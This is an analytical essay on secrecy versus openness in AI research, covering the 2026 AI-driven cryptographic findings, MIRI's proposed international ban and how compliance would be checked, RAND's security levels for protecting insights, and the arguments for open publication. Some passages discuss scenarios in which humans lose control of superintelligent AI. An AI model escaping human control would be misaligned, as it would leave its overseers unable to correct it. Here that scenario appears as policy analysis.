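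Even without an order, the companies may not have felt entirely free to refuse. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, the agency that asked for a pause also had influence over when the companies could release their next products. Without a licensing law, this power would depend on cooperation, which a company could in theory end at some commercial risk. VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime but thinks the cooperation over encryption was smart.

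The companies have set no date for publishing their methods. They plan to move their own systems to new cryptography in the first half of 2027, but an executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, according to Matishak and Martin. Waiting until then would mean keeping the methods secret for almost nine years. IBM kept its technique secret for longer, but two companies found the 2026 weaknesses independently within months. They warned in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

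## The case for restricting dangerous AI research by law

As far as outsiders know, OpenAI and Anthropic could publish their cryptographic findings at any time. Some researchers consider voluntary restraint far too weak for AI research itself and want governments to restrict its most dangerous parts by law. The most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that began with technical work on AI safety and shifted toward policy in 2023.

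MIRI's researchers fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every kind of thinking. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that if companies build it soon, humans will by default lose control of it and probably die out, because nobody knows how to give such a system the goals its developers intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify drastic measures, and cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences. In that survey, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

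The proposals depend heavily on this premise, since few people would accept them to prevent a one-in-a-million risk. Aaron Scher of MIRI wrote or co-wrote most of the papers that make the case, so their agreement with one another is only weak evidence for it.

### Why controlling chips is not enough

AI progress depends mainly on computing power, data and algorithms. Computing power is the easiest of these for governments to control, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposed agreement notes that Nvidia designs most of these chips and TSMC makes them, using machines that only ASML produces. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. This is a strict limit, since developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations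 by 2025. The agreement would also require supervision of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

These limits would not work for long unless algorithms stopped improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s can do this in about a week. Anyone with half a million dollars could then produce, without supervision, a model that the agreement now bans as too dangerous. Officials could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong anyway.

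Steady progress would give officials some warning, but a sudden advance might give them none. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing required about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs far less computing than today's neural networks.

The threefold figure comes from years when well-funded companies could run all the experiments they wanted. A ban on large training runs would presumably slow the search for better algorithms too, although nobody has established publicly how much that search depends on computing power. So four years may be too pessimistic. But even at half that rate of progress, the limits would last only about eight years, and Scher and colleagues want a halt that could continue for decades.

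If algorithms need controlling, the controls have to come before publication. Inspectors can seize chips or switch them off, but they can't make people forget a method they have read about. Barnett and Scher leave open the question of how to limit the spread of an algorithmic secret after its release. Waiting until AI is clearly dangerous would also make control harder, because officials would have to restrict the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

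### A secrecy law and a ban

Mark and Scher discuss a classification scheme, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, that would cover research done outside government. Scientists who published classified findings would face penalties like those for revealing other classified information. They call this a sound policy but do not endorse it as a priority. Their aim is to identify the legal challenges it would face.

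Mark and Scher also have practical doubts. A would-be bomb maker needs nuclear material that is very hard to get, but people can share AI research, and even begin developing AI, on a personal computer. They advise Congress to avoid blanket bans on research and concentrate on direct and immediate threats, partly because free-speech law may require it.

Mark and Scher also worry that officials would be too slow. An important new regulation normally goes through two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a public comment period of 30 to 60 days. Together these can take seven or eight months, not counting drafting. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI classification from the reviews and the comment period. The rules would then be more up to date, but outside scientists would lose their main chance to point out that a definition covered harmless work.

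The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes much further. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join later. It would restrict research that greatly improves general-purpose AI or greatly reduces the computing power needed to build it. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on ways of training models outside monitored facilities. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

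An international technical body would sort the restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned. Scientists could continue controlled research as long as their government monitored it and let the body review it. They could not do banned research, and governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing it. The body could move the boundary as the technology changed, unless the agreement's governing council vetoed the move.

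A secrecy law, like a patent secrecy order, would let a company keep using a new training method that it was forbidden to publish. The law would therefore not address the danger MIRI fears most, the model itself, though it might be acceptable if the main danger were a terrorist reading the paper. The agreement, by contrast, would have barred the company's engineers from looking for the method.

A ban still needs some secrecy, because people can make a forbidden discovery by accident while doing permitted work. The agreement would require each country to set up secure ways of reporting and containing such discoveries. AI companies also have valuable unpublished methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that if these methods stayed secret, an illegal project would have to start from public knowledge, perhaps several months behind the frontier. That would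 delay the project but not stop it, and Scher admits that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect.

Scher and colleagues cite the born-secret rule and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents, but both restrict disclosure, not research, so they support secrecy much better than a ban. Scher and colleagues overstate the Act's reach when they write that it can stop inventors from using their inventions. Their closest precedent for giving up research is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to guidelines that ruled out certain recombinant DNA experiments. The guidelines were voluntary and covered a few especially dangerous experiments, not the main business of an industry.

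The authors accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as the United States and China notifying each other of major training runs. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It recommends against starting with measures that let AI research continue, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

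### Checking that researchers comply

A ban would achieve little if the United States and China each suspected the other of ignoring it. How hard it would be to check depends partly on how many people inspectors would have to watch. Scher and colleagues give these rough estimates:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
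| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

Scher puts the number of researchers who matter in the thousands or tens of thousands. The figure of 5,000 is little more than a guess, based on a count of 2,708 contributors in the published credits of six AI models and an allowance for companies that publish no such lists. Scher also expects, speculatively, that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. It seems reasonable that most engineers at large companies would obey the law. The remaining few percent could still be a serious problem if they worked for a government that had decided to cheat.

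Scher lists 28 ways to verify compliance. One is prepublication review, in which high-risk organizations would send their results to inspectors before publishing them. The law would require this review, unlike the NSA's scheme for cryptographers in the 1980s, which was voluntary. Inspectors might use automated classifiers to keep delays short.

The law could also require researchers to register their plans before starting work, as scientists already do for clinical trials. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, and it would make it harder for violators to plead ignorance. But the results of research are difficult to predict, so inspectors would probably approve some projects that turned out to be dangerous and block some harmless ones.

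Another option is to place full-time auditors inside AI companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Under the draft agreement, the auditors would come from the United States and China, so a Chinese auditor in an American laboratory might see the methods that the secrecy rules were meant to protect. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their plan.

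None of these measures would catch a secret government laboratory, which would not publish, register or admit auditors. For these projects, Scher has most confidence in intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The commission offers informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

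Scher thinks the hardest problem is a data center that inspectors don't know about. The problem gets worse as AI learns to do AI research, because a hidden project would then need chips but hardly any people. The estimates of how many researchers to watch would stop being useful, and there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but anyone can copy a model, and a small one may run on an ordinary computer.

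The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 weaken an assumption behind the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues thought inspectors could concentrate on training because, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem capable of substantially advancing AI research. The best models are now probably of some use for finding better training methods, so inspectors would also have to monitor what people use existing models for.

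Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be, and warns that governments could misuse verification tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Responding to a similar worry, Scher and colleagues argue that having no agreement is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, governments would gain intrusive powers well before there was much danger for them to prevent.

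### Whether secrecy would hide the danger

A secrecy law could protect the projects it was meant to prevent, because a government could use it to build superintelligence in secret. If AI research became classified, journalists and independent scientists would know less about what the leading laboratories were doing, and an engineer who spoke out might go to prison.

The draft agreement forbids countries from concealing their activities from satellites and other means of verification. It cancels nondisclosure agreements that would stop people from reporting violations, and it bars governments from prosecuting whistleblowers. A country that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the governing council's approval.

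The inspections have a serious weakness. The council has to approve each one by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. The treaty draft that accompanied the book was stronger, since a simple majority of a 15-member council could order an inspection. Scher and colleagues probably dropped majority approval to make the plan more acceptable to the two powers. They count on each country's spies as a second check, but concede that a small project with a few researchers and ordinary hardware could escape notice.

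Even if the system worked, it would mostly inform governments, and the public would have to trust that officials were watching one another. According to MIRI, the technical body would keep the details of its own tests of new AI models secret by default, and its head could release them only to reduce the risk of extinction.

These replies also depend on having an agreement. The scheme that Mark and Scher discuss is a national law, with no foreign inspectors and no special protection for whistleblowers. Unless Congress added an exception, an American engineer who told an international body about a hidden project could be guilty of revealing classified research. Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether tight security at AI companies might be harmful because it stops other countries from seeing what the companies are doing.

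The order of events therefore matters. If Congress classified AI research before the United States reached an agreement with China, Chinese officials would see American papers disappear without knowing whether the research had stopped. Like the Soviet physicist who noticed the missing fission papers, they might well assume it had continued.

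## The case for guarding AI know-how from rival states

MIRI's researchers want the most dangerous AI research to stop everywhere. Other advocates of secrecy see it as a way to keep America's lead. They want American research to continue, mostly at full speed, as long as China and other rivals cannot steal the results.

### Aschenbrenner's warning of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought American companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as human experts in most fields, by around 2027. He expected superintelligence to follow and to decide any military contest. A rival that copied the finished model's weights would get the same capabilities without spending the trillions of dollars they had cost to develop.

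Aschenbrenner wanted to protect both weights and algorithmic insights, but he thought the insights were more urgent. Stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would not have helped China much. Weights would become vital once a model could do AI research by itself, because a thief could put copies of it to work at once. But companies were already discovering the methods that AGI would depend on. He thought these methods could be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. By his estimate, export controls on chips raised Chinese companies' computing costs only about threefold. In his view, the United States was going to great lengths to keep chips from China while more valuable secrets leaked at San Francisco parties. Without better security, he warned, China would have the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

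His best argument is that companies left to themselves will spend too little on security, even if they all agree that theft is a serious danger. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown for security may lose customers to an American competitor that doesn't. If every company accepts the slowdown, none of them falls behind the others, and the country keeps 90% of its progress to itself instead of sharing all of it.

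Aschenbrenner also appealed to people who worry more about AI than about China. He argued that American developers with a lead of one or two years could stop to fix a dangerous model, but would probably feel they had to press on if their lead were only one or two months.

He did not think the task was hopeless. Trading firms protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and perhaps only dozens of people at an AI company need to know the details of a particular breakthrough. His historical precedent is weaker. He wrote that physicists imposed secrecy on fission research "just in time", but the German army may have understood the problem with its graphite anyway.

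### What has happened since

The 24-month period in Aschenbrenner's prediction ended in June 2026, and no publicly known theft matches it. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, described the main known cases to senators that April in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took confidential files in 2022 and 2023, many of them about Google's AI chips, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. In spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies. The first two thefts happened before Aschenbrenner wrote, and the third was mainly of data. The lack of a known match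 is only mildly reassuring, because successful spies are not caught and taken to court.

At least one important idea reached China without anyone needing to steal it. Aschenbrenner expected the next breakthrough to involve reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, trained this way to work through a problem before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method four months later.

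Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the American lead over Chinese models was rarely more than six to 12 months, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Leaked secrets could explain the short lead, but so could the skill of Chinese researchers.

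Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more recent case for keeping a lead. It argues that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI for repression and war, that a close race would discourage safety testing, and that a lead of 12 to 24 months is still possible. But it considers chips the most important ingredient. Better algorithms come from experiments that need computing power, so a country with more chips should also find better methods. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought the key algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than having a cluster of chips even a hundred times larger. If Anthropic is right, guarding insights is a useful addition to chip controls but a poor substitute for them. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese competitors.

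### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published a detailed study of the problem in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts an earlier RAND framework for protecting weights, with advice from 20 experts.

A company can keep its model weights on a few servers and limit how fast data leaves them. This helps because the file is large, on the order of several terabytes for a leading model, according to Toner. But an algorithmic insight may be a single sentence, and it can exist at once in code on a laptop, a design document, a chat message and the memory of everyone who worked on it, so securing one copy does little to protect the others.

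RAND's researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is fairly hard to steal. The main idea of the transformer, which mattered far more than most such systems, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Outsiders can also work out some insights by studying a company's products, and RAND gives the concept of reasoning models as an example.

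A rival can use stolen model weights immediately, but it needs enough chips, data and engineers to use a stolen algorithmic insight. A rival with those resources can apply the insight to one model after another. Because algorithms are improving so quickly, the insight could save that rival a lot of work.

The study lists 44 routes by which insights can leak, in nine categories. Most involve familiar kinds of espionage, such as breaking into computers, stealing passwords, tampering with suppliers' products, entering buildings, and bribing or planting employees. RAND took 38 of the routes from its work on weights and added six, including former employees and conversations in which someone gets an employee to reveal more than they meant to. AI itself also creates newer risks. For example, an internal coding assistant with access to all the company's files may show one team's secrets to another.

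The experts worried most about people, including loyal employees who talk too freely at a conference. They also thought an amateur could use several of the routes, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. AI models have become much better at hacking since the experts met in May 2025, so amateurs can probably do more now.

### What the five levels ask of staff

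RAND defines five security levels, each designed to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. A company at any level must also meet the requirements of all lower levels.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Main additional demands on staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and $1,000 | Sign nondisclosure agreements and use secure logins |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Take security training, share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and follow a formal process when leaving the company |
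| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Pass a background check, accept spot checks and monitoring for unusual behavior, and use no personal devices for research |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's resources | Get approval for foreign travel, report relationships that could expose them to pressure, submit papers and posts for review, and accept searches on leaving secure areas |
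| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, $1 billion and a leading state's resources | Hold a government clearance or an equivalent, do all sensitive work on site, accept tighter travel limits, and possibly live on or next to the site |

Even for level 5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim it would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Above level 1, the main principle is compartmentalization, which means dividing the secrets so that few people know all of them. At level 2 this is just a habit of telling fewer colleagues. At level 3 each compartment has a code name and a list of authorized people, and at level 4 it has its own encryption keys. At level 5, people in the most sensitive compartments cannot work in any other. This would be particularly hard for AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

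In their RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would probably need to do to protect a given insight from a given attacker, and leave the company to decide whether that protection is worthwhile. They take no position on whether society would be better off if companies shared a particular insight or kept it secret, so people who cite the study as a recommendation to keep AI research secret are reading too much into it.

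The experts mostly agreed that levels 4 and 5 would be very expensive, but disagreed about whether they were worth it. Those from intelligence agencies tended to think shielded rooms and similar physical measures were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it. Only one participant took part as an expert in AI research, so the group was better qualified to judge the threat than the damage to research. Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown was an illustration, and the real slowdown at the top levels could easily be greater.

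### Where company security ends

A company can require much of this by contract. It can screen new employees, review their papers before publication, and fire anyone who takes a secret project home. Criminal law already supports the company to some extent. Prosecutors charged Ding, for example, under the Economic Espionage Act.

But a company cannot issue a government security clearance or search an intelligence agency's files to check whether a job applicant has worked for a foreign intelligence service. Toner adds that state employment law may discourage companies from vetting and monitoring staff as closely as they would need to for serious protection against insiders. RAND's top security level also uses the US intelligence agencies' standard for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets, and such facilities can take years to build and accredit. RAND therefore advises companies that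 might need levels 4 or 5 to start planning now, and expects that some measures will need the government's help.

Aschenbrenner cited an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal AGI weights if it made this its top priority, even if private companies ran a crash security program. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the chance to less than 10%. Aschenbrenner also wanted the state to threaten people with prison for leaking secrets.

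Government help could change who controls the research. Clearances normally exist to protect classified information, and a private company's own methods are usually unclassified. The obvious solution is to put the most sensitive work under a government contract, but that might give the government enough control over the results to classify them. A company that only wanted better protection from spies could then lose its freedom to publish, without Congress passing any secrecy law for AI.

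The top level would also exclude many of the people who do the research. RAND describes limiting access to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which briefly covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, showed how disruptive such a rule could be. Toner wants "a scalpel", meaning careful checks on individuals with access to the most sensitive secrets, rather than measures against immigrants in general.

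### Security at the laboratories in December 2026

The leading companies are well short of the top levels. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The story relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, as Daily Sabah notes. But Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said much the same on the record.

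These ratings use RAND's scale for model weights. The scale for insights includes the same measures and adds more, so a company that falls short of level 3 for weights must also fall short of level 3 for insights. Its know-how is probably less secure than its models.

Anthropic has been fairly open about the limits of its security. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the stronger protections the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. (Level 3 is on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's.) *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarizes the company's later admission that these protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states with new hacking methods, and that no leading developer can yet stop them. Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse, because stealing a model's weights becomes more attractive as companies block legitimate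 or semi-legitimate ways of copying it.

Amodei has since tried to combine tighter security with a slower pace. In September he argued that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and called for stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has fixed over 18,000 security issues and built restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, and is moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring.

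Six weeks is about a tenth to a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. The national lead may shrink by less, because other American companies can keep training, but Anthropic suffers a delay that they avoid. This is the incentive problem that Aschenbrenner described, and it is the best reason to make security compulsory. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the government should require the laboratories to do a lot more. In a response quoted by ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic called protecting the most powerful models a national security matter that needs cooperation between government and industry.

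### How much of China's progress comes from theft

Toner's testimony supports better security but challenges a common argument for it. She told the senators that basing policy on the assumption that China's advances come only from theft would be a mistake, because Chinese AI scientists are innovative.

The hearing took place amid reports of distillation, or training a model on a rival model's answers. Anthropic had counted over 16 million exchanges that three Chinese companies used for this, through more than 24,000 accounts. Toner accepted that distillation helps them but thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. It can replace part of training but cannot reproduce a whole model. Searching researchers' bags would not stop it, because the copying company gets the answers as a paying customer. Know-how also moves between companies and countries when researchers change jobs.

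Toner also warned companies against using trade secrecy as an excuse to hide risks. She wants them to disclose their safety test results, the goals they train their models to pursue, and how far AI is automating their research. Little of this would help a competitor build a better model. A developer could therefore closely guard its training methods and still tell the government what its models can do.

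Another witness, Mark Cohen, went further, writing in China IPR's *Upcoming Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026) that an excessive focus on theft had not made the United States more competitive.

Supporters of tighter control replied mainly with evidence that theft is widespread. The chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee called the threat "alarming, persistent and pervasive" in the committee's *Grassley Sounds the Alarm on Chinese Theft of American Intellectual Property* (2026). A former CIA officer told the Senate hearing that a Google engineer had used stolen AI secrets to build a company, according to *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony* (Macias, 2026). The next day, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI technology, Legis1 reports. Toner had described several thefts herself, so none of this contradicts her.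 The evidence shows that China steals, but it doesn't establish how much of China's progress depends on theft.

Theft could matter a great deal even if it explains only a small part of China's progress. When the lead over China is less than a year, one stolen method that saves four months of work is a serious loss. Chinese talent also strengthens the case for secrecy in one respect. Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories as having world-class researchers but too few chips, so they could make very good use of a stolen method that saves computing power. But those researchers are also the people most likely to discover the method themselves.

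## The case for open AI research with narrow exceptions

If Chinese researchers will probably discover a method themselves, keeping it secret only delays them, while American scientists go without it in the meantime. People who think the delay doesn't justify that loss want publication to remain the norm for AI research. Most accept some exceptions, but want secrecy to be rare, brief and limited to dangerous details. Their arguments support rather different policies.

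### What defenders learn from attacks

The argument that publication helps defenders is strongest in cryptography. Mathematicians can't prove that most encryption methods are secure, so the best evidence for a method is that many experts have tried and failed to break it. Edward Parker and Michael Vermeer made this point in a 2022 article excerpted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Hack Post-Quantum Cryptography Now So That Bad Actors Don't Do It Later*. A researcher had just reported using a single laptop to break a proposed encryption algorithm that no one yet depended on.

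Failed attacks are therefore worth publishing too. If an AI company attacks ten ciphers, breaks one and announces only that success, outsiders don't learn that the other nine withstood its attacks. In a November 2026 opinion article, the cryptographer Chris Peikert asked AI companies to publish their unsuccessful attempts and to give academics access to their strongest models. According to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, Peikert warned that uncertainty could lead people to abandon sound encryption schemes.

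Peikert belongs to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 researchers who came together that month to assess newly discovered weaknesses and advise on disclosing them. In its first statement, quoted by thezvi, the group urged the leading AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had spent on each. Anthropic's lattice papers show why this could help. One described a new attack, but the other three increased the company's confidence in a related family of methods, as The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports. If Anthropic had kept all four secret, defenders would have missed the reassuring results as well as the new attack.

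Publishing this information carries a risk that the group's statement, as quoted, does not address. If a company listed the systems that had resisted attack and left out a famous one, attackers would know to target it. The company might have to delay the list until engineers had replaced the weak system.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, objects to slowing the research itself. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a weakness in a system people use. But she argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, and that slowing legitimate research does not stop adversaries from making similar ones. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products,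 so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography.)

Events in 2026 support her point about independent discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic and a separate team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also attacked HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review, by different mathematical routes.

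However, Goldwasser's argument supports looking for weaknesses much better than it supports publishing them. A company could accept her whole argument, search as hard as it can, and tell only the people who need to replace the vulnerable system. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cite her argument and then say they are withholding their methods. Slowing adversaries may also be useful even if nobody can stop them, because defenders need time to move to new systems.

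### When publishing helps attackers more

Researchers had a similar argument about AI in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the weights of its larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Drawing on ideas from computer security, critics replied that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was pointless.

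Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that software bugs were a poor guide to AI. They asked whether attackers and defenders would each get the knowledge without publication, and whether each could use it. They also asked whether a good defense existed and how much it would cost to spread. The answers vary a lot between fields:

| Published knowledge | Possible defense | How easily the defense spreads |
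|---|---|---|
| A software bug | A patch, often ready within weeks | Very easily, through automatic updates |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Giving up master keys | With difficulty, because people must change locks by hand |
| How to enrich uranium, in the 1960s | No adequate defense against nuclear bombs | Does not apply |
| How to imitate a person's voice with AI | Detecting fake voices, or no longer trusting voices on the telephone | With difficulty, because people rely on voices to recognize each other |

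Publishing a software bug can leave everyone safer because a patch removes the bug completely, but publishing a centrifuge design does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often resemble the voice example, because AI imitates what people do and so exploits ordinary social habits. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than it helped in "a significant fraction of cases".

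They were less pessimistic about some threats to large online platforms. Facebook employed many AI researchers, who might well discover a new technique before its attackers did. But automatic detection had limits. When the developers of Grover, a fake-news generator, filtered its articles through a detector, the ones that got through were harder to spot.

Shevlane and Dafoe also explain who gains most from a paper. A state with a first-rate AI laboratory might discover the method itself, and a lone criminal might not understand it. Publication most helps people between these extremes, in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", who can use a discovery but could not have made it. The central idea helps skilled groups, the code helps less skilled ones, and the weights help anyone who cannot afford to train a model. This partly supports publishing a finding while withholding the code or weights,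 though Shevlane and Dafoe warn that other researchers often produce the missing tools soon afterward.

They reject the common excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway, and say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good answer to a scientist deciding about a single paper, and a secrecy law could in principle impose such a decision on a whole country. It is a weaker answer to Goldwasser, because the adversaries she has in mind are in other countries and would not obey the law.

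The paper considers only security and leaves out the benefits of open science for economic growth and knowledge, which could outweigh a modest increase in misuse. It also dates from the time of GPT-2, and its framework has held up better than the specific fear that prompted it. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019 after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Later work has tested only part of the case for openness. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to its Mythos model to find flaws in software. Zero-days, flaws that attackers are already exploiting when the flaws become public, declined after the program began. The study also cites earlier research showing that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude once it is public. So even for software, the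 study supports giving defenders a head start more than it supports immediate publication. It doesn't test harms that nobody can patch.

Academic incentives may make the problem worse. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that a surprising attack is easier to publish than a defense, because an attack only has to work once, while a defense has to withstand everything reviewers can think of. If so, publishing research openly will not automatically favor defenders.

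Security researchers have good reasons to distrust secrecy. According to *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), they broadly agree that transparency often protects a system better than hiding how it works. But this principle is mainly a reason not to rely on the secrecy of one's own designs, and it does not require a researcher who finds a weakness in someone else's system to publish it the same day.

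### Controlling use instead of information

A government can also leave information alone and control what people do with it. Zhang and Henderson end their article on nuclear secrets and AI by suggesting that governments should perhaps focus on "downstream interventions". They don't specify any, but one example is guarding plutonium, which John Aristotle Phillips wanted to encourage by designing a bomb as a student. Even with an excellent design, nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium.

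Similarly, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. They can do this regardless of whether the customer learned about the virus from a journal, a colleague or an AI model. AI companies can monitor their users and make their models refuse certain requests. OpenAI and Anthropic are strengthening these safeguards so that their models will not help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

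These controls let harmless researchers keep reading and publishing, and they still work after a secret has leaked. But they work only when misuse requires something that can be controlled. Enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make, whereas a person can use a new attack on encryption with an ordinary computer. Zhang and Henderson concede that nobody can take a model's weights back after a release, so a company can control the model's use only while the weights stay on its servers. A person could consistently favor publishing AI methods openly and keeping some models' weights private.

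Whether this approach would work against superintelligence depends on chips, the nearest thing AI has to enriched uranium. MIRI's researchers want to control chips too, but they expect better algorithms to make those controls ineffective over time. If they are right, controlling materials would work for a few years and then fail, partly because of the published research.

### Secrecy and power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, warned in a 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, that tight control of AI could create the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent. He argued that if only a few companies could have full access to the best models, those companies and the governments able to demand access would gain power over everyone else, while outsiders would have less chance to study the models or build defenses. Howard preferred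 regulating harmful uses to regulating model development.

Howard was mainly attacking proposals to license AI models, but his argument applies at least as well to secret research. People can buy access to a model without knowing how it works, but they cannot examine a discovery they have never heard of. Shevlane and Dafoe also note that open research lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on, which outsiders need to know to hold the laboratories accountable.

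The cryptographic findings of 2026 gave a small example of this. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that on November 30, two members of Congress asked a committee chairman to arrange a classified briefing with OpenAI, Anthropic and federal officials about AI's potential to break encryption. Asking for a briefing is normal oversight, but even lawmakers had to request information that employees of two companies already had. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, complained that people were trying to work their way up "the leak chain", according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Better Disclosure of Cryptographic Advances*.

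Like Howard, MIRI's researchers fear that a handful of people will control superintelligence, but they want to stop anyone from building it. Howard's solution works only if power spreads along with knowledge, which is doubtful when training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips. Publishing a better training method might help the richest companies most. His argument is more persuasive against a law that lets those companies continue in secret than against a ban that stops them too.

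### Publishing after a delay

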